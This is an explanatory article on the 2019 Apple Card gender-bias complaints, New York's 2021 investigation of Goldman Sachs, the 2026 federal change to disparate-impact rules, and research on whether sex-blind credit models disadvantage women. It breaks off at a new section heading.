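# The 2019 Apple Card gender-bias controversy and New York's investigation

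## The Apple Card complaints of November 2019

Apple and the investment bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card for iPhone users, in the United States in August 2019. That November, David Heinemeier Hansson, a Danish software developer, complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, and blamed a sexist algorithm. Other couples, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and his wife, described similar gaps. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it faulted the bank's customer service and transparency. The episode set off a wider argument about whether automated lending can disadvantage women and how much banks should tell customers about their credit terms.

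### One card, one applicant

Apple advertised the card as "created by Apple, not a bank". The bank Goldman Sachs set the credit policy, did the underwriting and ran customer service, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Goldman Sachs still issues the card, but Apple (2026) announced in January that Chase would take over in about 24 months.

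Underwriting is a lender's process for deciding whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. For a credit card, one of those terms is the credit limit, the most the cardholder may owe at one time. Lenders rely heavily on the applicant's credit file, a credit bureau's record of past borrowing and repayment. Scoring companies turn the file into a credit score, a number meant to predict how reliably the person will repay. Each person has more than one score, because Fair Isaac produces the well-known FICO scores, the bureaus produce their own, and many lenders build others in-house. The scores vary with the formula and with which bureau's file is used. Lenders also consider income, which applicants report on the application. One spouse can therefore have a better credit score than the other and still look like the weaker applicant to a bank.

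At its launch the Apple Card allowed neither joint accounts nor authorized users. On a joint account, the lender assesses both people and both are fully liable for the debt. An authorized user can spend on someone else's account, generally without being legally liable for the debt, and the lender does not check that person's credit history. Couples who pool their money often use one of these arrangements and so share a single credit limit. With the Apple Card, each spouse had to apply alone and received a separate limit a few minutes later, which made it very tempting to compare the two. The blog post *Apple Card’s Outsourced Algorithm* (2019) quotes the technology writer Josh Centers, who thought the story would probably never have reached the news if Apple had offered joint accounts from the start.

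### The law in 2019

Before the 1970s, American lenders typically asked a woman, married or single, for a male co-signer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) banned lending discrimination based on sex or marital status, and a federal rule, Regulation B, implements it. In 2019 that rule covered two forms of discrimination.

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex. A bank would do this if it halved the limit of every applicant it knew to be a woman. Disparate impact, also called the "effects test", concerns a neutral policy that leaves a protected group worse off, even if nobody intends harm. For example, a bank might give low limits to anyone with few accounts in their own name, when more women than men are in that position. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which Dodd Frank Update quotes, such a policy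 could break the law unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way. A gap between women's and men's average limits would therefore have raised the question of illegal discrimination, but would not have been enough to answer it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of Regulation B, has since removed the effects test from the rule, effective 21 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The ban on disparate treatment remains. Both tests were in force during the 2019 dispute over the Apple Card.

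### From a Twitter thread to the Senate

Hansson, who created the web-programming framework Ruby on Rails, began posting about his and his wife Jamie's credit limits on Thursday 7 November. "Apple's black box algorithm thinks I deserve 20x the credit limit she does," he wrote in a tweet that MacDailyNews (2019) reproduced. The couple filed joint tax returns, had been married for a long time and lived in a community-property state, where spouses jointly own what either earns or acquires during the marriage. He also said Jamie had the better credit score.

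Much of his anger was about the response the couple got when they asked why. He said that they dealt with six representatives of Apple and Goldman Sachs, several layers of management and an internal investigation, and that nobody could see into the system that had set the limit but everyone was sure it did not discriminate. *New York probing Apple Card for alleged gender discrimination after viral tweet* (Thorbecke, 2019) quotes a television interview in which he recalled being told, "This is just how it is and you just have to accept that." At the time, the bank required new cardholders to wait six months before they could get a higher limit.

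Hansson did not accuse the staff of bias. He argued that what the algorithm did mattered regardless of anyone's intent, so his complaint was closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment. His tweets were not entirely consistent about the cause. In some he said flatly that the algorithm discriminated. In another he listed biased historical data, wrong inputs that nobody could correct, programming errors and malice as possible causes, and said customers would "never be able to know" which it was. The wrong inputs could be ordinary data errors that had nothing to do with sex.

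Linda Lacewell, who headed the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), read the thread on the morning of Saturday 9 November and replied on Twitter that her department would look into it. DFS had authority over the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs Bank USA, because the bank holds a New York charter. The department confirmed an investigation the same day, and its spokesman said that an algorithm that "intentionally or not" led to discriminatory treatment of women would violate state law. Goldman Sachs also issued its first denial that Saturday, telling Bloomberg that it based its decisions on creditworthiness and never on gender or any other characteristic the law protects.

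Wozniak joined in on Saturday, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today. "The same thing happened to us. I got 10x the credit limit," he wrote, adding that he and his wife had no separate accounts or assets and that it was hard to reach a person to correct it. In a second tweet early on Sunday, he said Apple should share the responsibility with Goldman Sachs.

On Sunday 10 November the bank published a longer statement, printed in MacRumors' *Regulators Looking Into Claims of Gender Discrimination in Apple Card Credit Decisions* (2019). The bank said that each Apple Card account belonged to one person and that it assessed each applicant separately on income, credit scores, existing debt and how the person had managed that debt. Two members of one family could therefore get very different decisions. The statement did not address the Hanssons' case, presumably because a bank cannot discuss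 a customer's finances in public. The same day, Lacewell published an essay inviting anyone who felt unfairly treated to contact DFS.

On Monday 11 November, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, who had so far appeared only in her husband's tweets, gave her own account in *About the Apple Card* (Heinemeier Hansson, 2019). She wrote that she had held credit in the United States for far longer than David, had never paid late and had no debts. They shared all their financial accounts, she wrote, and her credit score was higher than his. She had a successful career before they met, but was now raising three children and had to put "homemaker" on her tax returns, though she described herself as a millionaire. Apple Card representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score", and gave her no way to make her case. A manager who knew about the tweets then told her that her limit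 would rise to match David's, again without any real explanation. She took no comfort from the increase, writing that "Justice for another rich white woman is not justice at all."

That evening, Carey Halio, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs Bank USA, said that the bank had never based decisions on gender. She went further than the earlier statements by adding that "we do not know your gender or marital status" when a person applies. To explain the low limits, she wrote that in many cases the customer's existing cards were supplemental cards on a spouse's account, which could leave that customer with little credit history of their own. Customers who thought this applied to them could ask the bank to reconsider. MacRumors (2019) noted that an outside firm had reviewed the bank's decision process for bias.

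Within days of the complaints, the bank reviewed both couples' credit files again and raised each wife's limit to match her husband's, as DFS later recorded. The bank also dropped the six-month wait.

David Solomon, Goldman Sachs's chief executive, repeated the denial later in the month and promised more openness about credit decisions, according to BGR's *Goldman CEO Denies Apple Card Gender Bias* (2019). Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown, both Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, sent the director of the CFPB a letter dated 25 November and made it public the next day. Goldman Sachs had started lending to consumers only in 2016, and the senators asked whether the bureau considered how new a lender or product was when choosing whom to examine. They also asked whether the bureau had ever examined Goldman Sachs's fair-lending controls and what standard it used for disparate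 impact. They requested answers by 9 December.

The senators mainly criticized the bureau itself, which they accused of neglecting fair-lending enforcement, and they qualified the allegations about the card with "if true." In their letter, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2019) published, they said that Wozniak's wife had a higher credit score than he did. The tweets of his that the press quoted don't mention credit scores. The Hanssons had made that claim about themselves, and less than three weeks later the senators seem to have attributed it to the wrong couple.

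### What a gap between two spouses can show

The Hanssons' credit limits were far apart, staff could not explain why, and the bank changed its decision quickly once the story was public. None of this is seriously disputed. Concluding that sex caused the gap is harder, because it requires knowing that husband and wife looked alike to the bank in every other respect. Most of what the couple made public concerned the household. Joint tax returns and shared accounts show what two people earn and own together, but Goldman Sachs assessed each of them separately.

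Some of Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's points concern her alone, and these are stronger. Lenders look for a long history with no late payments. But her credit score may not have been the one the bank used, since people often see a different score from the one a lender buys. Apple now warns applicants about this on its support page. Her income is also unclear. "Homemaker" suggests that she had little pay of her own, which might explain most of the low limit if she entered only that pay on the application. But applicants were invited to include income from someone else, such as a spouse, and if she entered the household's income, this explanation fails.

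The public never learned which. Hansson disclosed no income for either of them, and neither the couple nor the bank published what each had put on the application, what debts the bank saw against each name, or which accounts each held as the main borrower. Wozniak gave even less to go on. Halio's explanation has the same weakness from the other side: she gave no count for her "many cases" and did not say whether either famous couple was among them. (DFS, with access to the files, later found that spouses who complained typically had different scores and borrowing records.)

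The decision to raise the wives' limits is also ambiguous. The bank may have found a mistake and corrected it, or it may have given in to an angry celebrity whether or not it had made one. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson plainly leaned towards the second explanation. Neither explanation would show whether the original decision had anything to do with her sex.

Halio's claim that the bank did not know applicants' sex is more useful, but it answers only part of the charge. If true, it rules out the simplest kind of disparate treatment, in which a model takes sex as an input and scores women lower. It does not rule out disparate impact, which can occur even when the model does not use sex as an input.

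*The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019) describes a case in which the wife got the higher limit. *Fortune* journalist Jen Wieczner, who already had an Apple Card with a $20,000 limit, asked her husband to apply as a small experiment, and he got $7,500. Their credit scores were almost identical, both paid their cards in full each month, and neither carried any debt. The case disproves any claim that the card always favoured husbands, though most critics were claiming less than that. One couple's limits cannot show that the card treated women and men equally on average, and Wieczner did not say they did. She thought that giving weight to individual income, or to accounts in a person's own name, might still count against married women as a group.

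Dozens of people answered Hansson with similar stories, but these add little to the evidence from single couples because the people who replied had selected themselves. Suppose, to use invented figures, that in 10,000 couples one spouse received at least ten times the other's limit, and that the wife had the lower limit in exactly half of them. If one in 50 of those wives' couples posted about it, and one in 1,000 of the other couples did, Twitter would have 100 stories about wives and five about husbands, even though the card favored neither sex. A thread that opens with the word "sexist" will naturally attract stories about wives, and Lacewell's call for complaints had a similar effect.

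The same selection can also hide harm. A single woman with an unfairly low limit has no husband's limit to compare it with, and may never suspect anything. People used to being refused credit may not bother to complain about another refusal. DFS found that almost all of those who wrote to it did so because their earlier experience with credit had led them to expect better. The complaints therefore came from people whom lenders had mostly treated well, out of the millions who applied for the card in its first few months. Nobody can tell from these complaints whether unfair treatment was common or rare. That would require the applications themselves, including those from people who never complained, and a comparison of women and men with similar incomes, debts and credit histories.

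## New York's investigation and its findings

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) could obtain those applications because it supervised Goldman Sachs Bank USA. It published its findings on 23 March 2021 (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Fair Lending*), about 16 months after Linda Lacewell answered Hansson's tweets. DFS had gathered three kinds of evidence, which differ widely in how much they can prove.

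### Records, complaints and applications

Investigators read several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman Sachs and Apple, met representatives of both companies, and interviewed witnesses, including applicants who had complained. Such evidence is best for detecting deliberate discrimination, since a policy of lower limits for women would probably have left some trace in the files or in staff's memories. DFS found no such policy or evidence that the bank had intentionally judged women and men by different standards. It also found that the bank had a program meant to keep protected characteristics out of its statistical model and to prevent disparate impacts. That supports Carey Halio's statement that the bank did not know applicants' sex, though the program's existence does not prove that it worked.

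DFS then asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. For each one, the bank could name the factors behind the decision, such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts, missed payments and share of available credit already in use. The decisions looked consistent with the bank's credit policy, and DFS considered none of the factors unlawful. This shows that the system's decisions could be explained, contrary to what customer service had told the Hanssons, but it is weaker evidence about discrimination. The bank was explaining its own decisions after the fact, and a consistently applied policy can still be unfair. The complainants were also the same self-selected group as before.

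The third kind of evidence, an analysis of the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, comes closest to the comparison that the complaints could not provide. The department's Consumer Examinations Unit, which regularly checks New York's state-chartered banks for lending discrimination, did the analysis. The data ran from the card's launch until the first complaints, before the publicity could change who applied or how the bank treated them.

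### How a regression compares women and men

The unit used regression analysis, a standard way of separating the influence of several factors on one outcome. DFS did not print its equation, but a simple one for credit limits might look like this:

limit = a + b × woman + c × credit score + d × income + e × debt + error

Here "woman" equals 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A computer finds the values of a, b, c, d and e that bring the predicted limits as close as possible to the real ones, and the error term is the difference that remains. The value b is the average difference between a woman's limit and a man's when their scores, incomes and debts are the same. If b were −2,000, women's limits would be $2,000 lower on average than those of men with the same scores, incomes and debts. To study approvals, analysts use a similar equation that predicts the chance of approval.

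Suppose a bank gives cards to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the only credit characteristic that affects the limit is whether the person's borrowing record is long or short.

| | Men | Average limit, men | Women | Average limit, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long record | 700 | $10,000 | 500 | $9,900 |
| Short record | 300 | $4,000 | 500 | $3,900 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | $8,200 | 1,000 | $6,900 |

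The raw gap between the average man and the average woman is $1,300. Among people with the same kind of record it is only $100. The other $1,200 arises because fewer of the women have long records. A regression on these figures would give:

limit = 4,000 + 6,000 × long record − 100 × woman

The remaining $100 could be a real difference or chance, depending on the margin of error. Suppose the limits of otherwise similar people vary with a standard deviation of $3,000. With 2,000 cardholders, the usual 95% margin of error on b would be about $270, so a $100 gap could easily be chance. With 400,000 cardholders, half of them women, the margin would be about $19, and a $100 gap would almost certainly be real, though small. Analysts can therefore detect quite small gaps in a data set as large as the one DFS had, provided that they know each applicant's sex and have the right credit characteristics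 to compare.

### What DFS concluded, and what it did not publish

DFS concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had "similar" outcomes when they applied for the card. It reported no evidence of disparate treatment of women or any other protected group, and no evidence of a disparate-impact violation.

In the invented example, DFS's conclusion is about the $100, not the $1,300. DFS did not say that women and men received the same limits on average, and their averages may well have differed. A regression that holds credit characteristics constant also cannot show whether the bank was right to rely on those characteristics.

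The conclusion is also hard to check, because DFS published no margin of error and no figure for the gap, either before or after adjusting for credit characteristics. The word "similar" could mean that the unit found no difference beyond chance, or that it found a small difference it did not consider a violation.

DFS also did not list the variables in its regression or say whether it studied approval, the credit limit, the interest rate or all of these. The choice of variables can change the result. In the invented example, an analyst who left out the length of the borrowing record would report a gap of $1,300 and might well suspect discrimination.

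It is also unclear how DFS determined applicants' sex. If the bank did not know it, as Halio said, the department had to get that information elsewhere or infer it, perhaps from first names. Wrong guesses make a gap between men and women look smaller. If DFS misclassified one woman in 20 and one man in 20, a true gap of $100 would appear as about $90. That error would hardly matter here, but a less accurate method could understate the gap by more.

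DFS has been more forthcoming in other cases. In October 2022 it fined Rhinebeck Bank, a small New York lender, $950,000 over car loans on which dealers could add their own markup to the interest rate. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, DFS found that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paid markups between 15% and 39% higher on average than white borrowers did. DFS also explained that it had estimated each borrower's race and national origin from names and addresses. A regulator has to justify a fine in a way that it doesn't have to justify closing a case, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it shows that DFS could have published such details about the Apple Card.

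The Rhinebeck case also supports the department's credibility. DFS found no intentional discrimination there and acted on the unequal results alone. Pillsbury's *NYDFS fair lending enforcement* describes three such actions, all based on disparate impact. Given that record, DFS was probably willing to find a disparate impact at Goldman Sachs if the data showed one.

The regression would not have covered the Hanssons, because they lived in a community-property state and New York is not one. Goldman Sachs presumably used the same model nationwide, in which case the result is also some evidence about applicants in other states. But DFS did not publish an explanation of the Hanssons' original limits.

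### Why spouses who share money get different limits

Many people who complained to DFS believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same credit terms. DFS called this a common misconception. When it looked more closely at these couples, it usually found differences between the spouses that remain even when they share a bank account.

In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit, while the other had a single card. Lenders regard experience with different kinds of debt as a sign of how someone will handle new debt, so a person who has paid off one card in full every month for years may get a lower limit than someone who has also repaid a mortgage and a student loan.

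A wife who is an authorized user on her husband's card can build some credit history, but lenders may give it less weight than an account of her own. If her husband falls behind on payments, her credit record can suffer, and after a divorce she may owe part of the debt. Community-property states divide such debts between the spouses, and even in New York a judge can assign card debt to the spouse who was only an authorized user. DFS advised people to open an account in their own name, however small, and reminded couples that a mortgage in one partner's name does little for the other partner's credit history.

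Spouses can also receive different credit decisions because they report different incomes. Federal rules require a card issuer to consider whether an applicant can afford the payments, but the issuer may count only the applicant's own resources or include money the applicant can reasonably expect to use, such as a spouse's salary. Goldman Sachs invited applicants to include a spouse's income, but a woman who entered only her own pay would have looked much poorer than her husband.

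These reasons explain differences between spouses without reference to sex, and they fit what Halio had said about supplemental cards. But DFS did not report how often the spouse with the thinner credit record was the wife, so we cannot tell from these reasons whether wives or husbands tended to fare worse. Jen Wieczner's concern about married women as a group is therefore unresolved.

### Old discrimination in new credit scores

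DFS did not claim that its findings cleared the wider credit system. In a statement issued with the report, quoted in Finextra's *Probe into Apple Card finds no evidence of gender discrimination*, the department called the inquiry "a reminder of disparities in access to credit". DFS argues in the report that although a lender may lawfully consider income, assets and credit history, past discrimination has shaped all of these, so a score built from them can carry its effects forward.

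Payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that New York prohibits, are one example. Repaying them does little for a borrower's credit score because payday lenders typically don't report repayment to credit bureaus, but unpaid loans often end up in credit files and can lower the score. Mortgage steering is another example. Wells Fargo settled with the federal government in 2012 after investigators found that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while offering better loans to similarly qualified white borrowers. Borrowers are more likely to default on a subprime loan than similar borrowers are on a prime one, so the steering could harm people's credit records long after it stopped. Lenders test new scoring models on past lending data, which may contain the effects of practices like these.

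The argument is plausible, but these examples are about race and poverty. For women, DFS relied mostly on history, such as the years when lenders expected a male co-signer, and on a general statement that women still tend to qualify for less credit than white men and pay more for it. It did not estimate how much this affected Apple Card decisions.

One possible remedy is to judge people on something other than their borrowing record, which Goldman Sachs tried in the months after the launch. It invited some applicants with little or no credit history to let Apple share their Apple device purchase history and the payment methods they had on file. The bank invited only people it would otherwise have declined, so the extra data could not hurt their chances. Those who passed this second check got a card with a limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the trial after concluding that the data did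 not make its underwriting more accurate. DFS found no violations connected with the trial.

### The federal rule of 2026

Federal and New York law on disparate impact have diverged since the investigation. The CFPB's final rule of 22 April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the effects test and provides that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. The bureau adopted its proposal largely unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

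The bureau based most of its reasoning on the wording of the law, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the federal laws on housing and on age discrimination at work, which both contain phrases about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex and other characteristics, which the bureau takes to refer to the lender's intent. The old effects test had relied on congressional committee reports from the 1970s, and the bureau held that these could not override the text of the law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, the bureau also had a constitutional concern that fear of liability could push lenders to balance their decisions by race.

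The remaining ban on disparate treatment covers disguised discrimination, so a bank that penalized a neutral-looking trait to disadvantage women would still break the law. If the bank didn't intend that effect, it would no longer violate Regulation B, even if it had no good business reason for penalizing the trait.

Critics reply that Congress meant ECOA to allow disparate-impact claims. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, notes that a Senate report tied ECOA to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case behind the effects test. Regulators then accepted disparate-impact claims for about 50 years, and Congress amended the law several times without ruling them out. The critics seem to have the stronger case on history, but the bureau has the stronger case on the law's wording. The federal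 appeals court in Washington, D.C., had already noted that ECOA lacks the phrase about adverse effects, although it did not decide whether the law allows disparate-impact claims. No appeals court has definitively ruled out such claims, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law.

Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts ECOA and that the bureau adopted it arbitrarily and without following required procedures. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) notes that they also argue a flaw in the acting director's appointment makes the rule invalid in any case. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on 21 July as planned. Judge Beryl Howell has given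 the two sides until 12 January 2027 to finish their written arguments. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court eventually, and the bureau may well win there.

The National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in that state on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is one of the organizations representing them.

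New York has kept its earlier position. On the day the federal rule appeared, DFS wrote to the institutions it regulates under the state's banking law, warning that credit decisions with a disparate impact "may constitute an unlawful discriminatory practice" under Section 296-a of the state's Executive Law, which covers both sex and marital status. The bureau accepts that lenders remain liable under state law. But President Trump's 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability promised a review of whether federal law overrides such state rules, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *NYDFS says disparate impact remains in effect* (2026).

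Courts have done little to test the department's reading. When DFS fined Rhinebeck in 2022, Consumer Finance Monitor noted that there seemed to be little case law on whether Section 296-a covers disparate impact. New York's legislature wrote the doctrine into state law in December 2025, but in a separate provision on housing (Dolgetta, 2026, *New York Codifies Disparate Impact*). Whether disparate impact applies to credit cards in New York still depends largely on how DFS and the courts interpret a more general ban on discrimination.

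## Whether a lender that ignores sex can still disadvantage women

Goldman Sachs said it could not have discriminated by sex because it did not know applicants' sex. Sarah Myers West, then a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied the week after Hansson's first tweets. She wrote that removing sex from a credit decision "may be harder than it sounds", because patterns of inequality could still influence the result even if applicants never state their sex. She added that the public had only the bank's word for how it made its decisions.

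Myers West had no evidence about the Apple Card's model. Her argument was general and can refer to two problems. A model's other inputs may correlate with sex, or the model may misjudge how likely women are to repay. A lender can have one problem without the other, and DFS's test could not have detected the misjudgment.

### Inputs that correlate with sex

Women and men differ on average in income, in the length of their borrowing records and in how many accounts they hold in their own names. A sex-blind model is not given the applicant's sex, but it still receives all of this information. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) measured how well sex could be predicted from the other inputs in a public set of credit data from Taiwan. The predictions had an AUC of 0.65, which means that, given one woman and one man picked at random, they would correctly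 identify which was which about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The inputs therefore carried some information about sex, but not a lot.

An input can be legitimate even if it correlates with sex. If the women who apply earn less than the men, they will get lower limits on average, but the bank can answer that income predicts default for both women and men. That defense is much weaker for an input that differs between women and men but barely predicts repayment.

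### A model that misjudges women's risk

Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men have identical credit files, with the same incomes, scores and debts. Over the next year, 40 of the women (4%) and 60 of the men (6%) default. A model trained on this data without sex as an input predicts a 5% risk for everyone, because the files are identical and 100 of the 2,000 borrowers defaulted. Suppose also that the bank grants a credit limit of $10,000 at a risk of 4%, $9,000 at 5% and $8,000 at 6%.

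| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 4% | 6% |
| Predicted default rate | 5% | 5% |
| Limit the bank grants | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Limit at the actual rate | $10,000 | $8,000 |

A regression like the one DFS used would compare women and men with the same files, and because both have $9,000 limits, it would show no effect of sex. That result would be correct, since the bank treated identical files identically. But the model overstates the women's risk by a quarter, so each woman's limit is $1,000 lower than it would be if the bank had judged her group's risk accurately.

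*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) also points out that an auditor who adjusts for every input a sex-blind model uses will find no effect of sex on its decisions. DFS's finding that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes is therefore roughly what any sex-blind model would produce, whether or not it estimated women's risk correctly.

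Finding this error requires checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates, separately for women and men. DFS reported no such check. Its data covered less than three months of lending, too short a time for many new cardholders to default.

The error gets worse when women are a minority of past borrowers. With 400 women and 1,600 men, and the same default rates as before, there would be 112 defaults among the 2,000 borrowers. The model would predict a default rate of 5.6% for both groups, which is almost right for the men but 1.6 percentage points too high for the women.

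Inputs that indirectly reveal sex can make this error smaller. If a model can use them to identify most of the women, it can learn that applicants like them default less often and predict their risk more accurately. The error would favor women in a market where they defaulted more often than men with the same files, because a sex-blind model would understate their risk and give them better terms than an accurate model would. We can only determine which group is disadvantaged by using data on real borrowers.

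Three studies have looked at such data. None of them examined the Apple Card.

### The card limits of a million mortgage borrowers

American credit files do not record sex, but mortgage records do. *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits* (2026), by Blascak and Tranfaglia, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the Federal Reserve Board, uses both. It links the records of about one million people who had taken out a mortgage alone and follows their total credit card limits from 2006 to 2017. It leaves out joint mortgages because the data did not show which credit file belonged to which applicant.

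Their main comparison uses 530,122 of these people, each observed two years after the mortgage. Men's total limits averaged $30,079 and women's $28,544, although the average credit score was 723 for both. The economists then compared people with similar incomes, credit scores, ages and numbers of cards, among other things, and found that men's total limits were $1,312 higher, or a little over 4%.

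Most of that gap comes from people with very high limits. At the 90th percentile, the point that only a tenth of borrowers exceed, men's limits were more than $3,400 higher than women's in most years. Blascak and Tranfaglia estimate that women's limits were $100 to $300 higher than men's at the median and below. At the median, though, men had higher limits in 2006, women had higher limits for some years from 2010, and men had higher limits again in 2014 and 2015.

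The result also depends on what the economists held constant. Men's lead grows to $3,218 without an adjustment for income. If the number of cards is not held constant, women come out $317 ahead, because they held slightly more cards than men (3.38 on average, against 3.22), with a lower average limit on each ($8,359 against $9,227). Comparing people with the same number of cards seems more relevant to a dispute about the limit on one card.

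To look for causes, Blascak and Tranfaglia used a decomposition, a method economists often apply to the wage gap. They fitted separate equations for men's and women's credit limits, then estimated how much women's limits would change if women had men's characteristics, or if women's characteristics counted for as much as men's. Suppose, for example, that an extra $10,000 of income goes with $1,000 more credit for a man and $800 more for a woman. The method would separate the effect of that $200 shortfall from the effect of any difference in income between men and women.

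The gap before adjustment was $1,499. Differences in characteristics accounted for $163 of it, or about 11%. Differences in the dollar amounts associated with those characteristics accounted for $1,313, or about 88%, and the remaining $23 came from the combination of the two.

It would be a mistake to read the 88% as discrimination, because this part of the gap also reflects whatever the data leave out, including employment, education, marital status and what a person earned when each card was opened. It also reflects people's own behavior, since someone who often applies for cards will build up a different total from someone who rarely does.

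Blascak and Tranfaglia think the likely causes of the gap are differences in work and income and in how women and men seek and manage credit. They consider deliberate discrimination unlikely, partly because card underwriting is now highly automated. Their results from counties with mass layoffs, which usually hit more men than women, give some support for the role of jobs. The gap there shrank to $278, which could be due to chance.

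Automated systems could still be biased. Women and men with similar incomes or credit scores were about equally likely to fall behind on payments, so higher risk does not seem to explain women's lower limits. But the similar rates also give no sign that credit scores overstated women's risk in this group. Women received fewer card offers by mail than men (2.09 on average, against 2.36), but among people with mortgages, the offers to women advertised higher limits.

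The study provides little evidence about couples like the Hanssons because it excludes everyone with a joint mortgage and measures total credit limits that people built up over many years on several cards. Blascak and Tranfaglia acknowledge that a small gap in total limits does not rule out gaps in the first limit on an individual card.

### The returns on loans to women and men

Coots and colleagues had a lender's full set of inputs and its customers' repayments, data that outside researchers rarely get. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019, with no human involved in approving or pricing them.

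One test for lending discrimination, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, compares the profitability of loans to women and men. If a lender charges each borrower an interest rate that fits the risk, the two groups' loans should be about equally profitable. If loans to women earn more, the lender has probably charged women too much for the risk they pose.

Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, because women defaulted less often (10.5% against 11.8%) but paid almost the same average interest rate (19.6% against 19.7%).

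The researchers tested two possible innocent explanations for the gap. The first was that a cautious lender may want a higher return on riskier loans. This lender did, but men were the riskier group, so the policy should have made loans to men more profitable, not less. The second was that men might have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. The researchers used a second dataset, of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, to estimate what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. Loans to women were still more profitable.

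The remaining question was calibration. The platform would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a sex-blind model from the same inputs. Its predictions matched men's actual default rates but slightly overstated women's, a smaller version of the error in the invented example. The platform's real prices suggested the same error, since women defaulted slightly less often than men who paid the same interest rate.

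Adding sex and race to the model removed the error. The researchers estimated that the lender's approval rate would then rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 0.5 points for men. Men's average interest rate would rise by 0.3 points, while women's would hardly change. The model's AUC, which measures how well it separates people who default from people who repay, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss that its model led it to overcharge women.

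Of the three, this study provides the best evidence that an American lender that ignores sex can still disadvantage women, but it covers only one platform and found a modest effect. It examines interest rates on loans, not credit limits on cards. It measures profits only on loans the platform made, so it cannot detect unfair refusals. The researchers inferred sex from first names, which probably understates the gap, and they could not do so for 17% of borrowers.

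The researchers also don't know why the women defaulted less than the model predicted. They suggest that people may differ in things no lender records, such as whether friends or family can help in a bad month. They cite other research in which credit scores overstated the risk of women with poor credit, so the problem may extend beyond this platform.

### A simulation of three kinds of law

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, had earlier asked whether the law itself could cause this kind of harm. They used records of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. According to Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, the data came from a country where lenders may use sex in their models, so the researchers could build models with and without that variable.

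Researchers simulated three sets of lending rules. Singapore lets lenders collect data on sex and use it in decisions. The European Union lets lenders collect the data but not use it to decide on individual applicants. The United States generally forbids both collecting and using the data outside mortgage lending.

The researchers measured discrimination by comparing the shares of approved women and approved men who were good borrowers. If the women a lender approves repay more often than the men it approves, it has probably set a higher bar for women. Anton Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that under the American rules, this discrimination was nearly 2.8 times as large as when lenders could use sex, and profits were about 0.25% lower. In one simulation described in the Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, letting lenders use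 sex cut women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

Ovchinnikov explains the mechanism using work experience. Suppose a woman with three years of experience is as reliable a borrower as a man with five. A model trained mostly on men's data, without information on applicants' sex, will apply a five-year standard to everyone. It will then reject women with three or four years who would have repaid.

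The simulation shows that the mechanism can matter in realistic data, but its numbers should not be applied to American credit cards because they come from one lender's borrowers abroad. A gap that grows 2.8 times may also still be small if it started out tiny. Machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical ones under these rules, so the study does not support the idea that complex algorithms are the main cause.

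Ovchinnikov's study had no data on the Apple Card, though he uses the card to introduce the problem as if the same thing had happened there. It may have, but nobody has publicly shown that women repaid Goldman Sachs more reliably than men with the same credit files.

### Should lenders know an applicant's sex?

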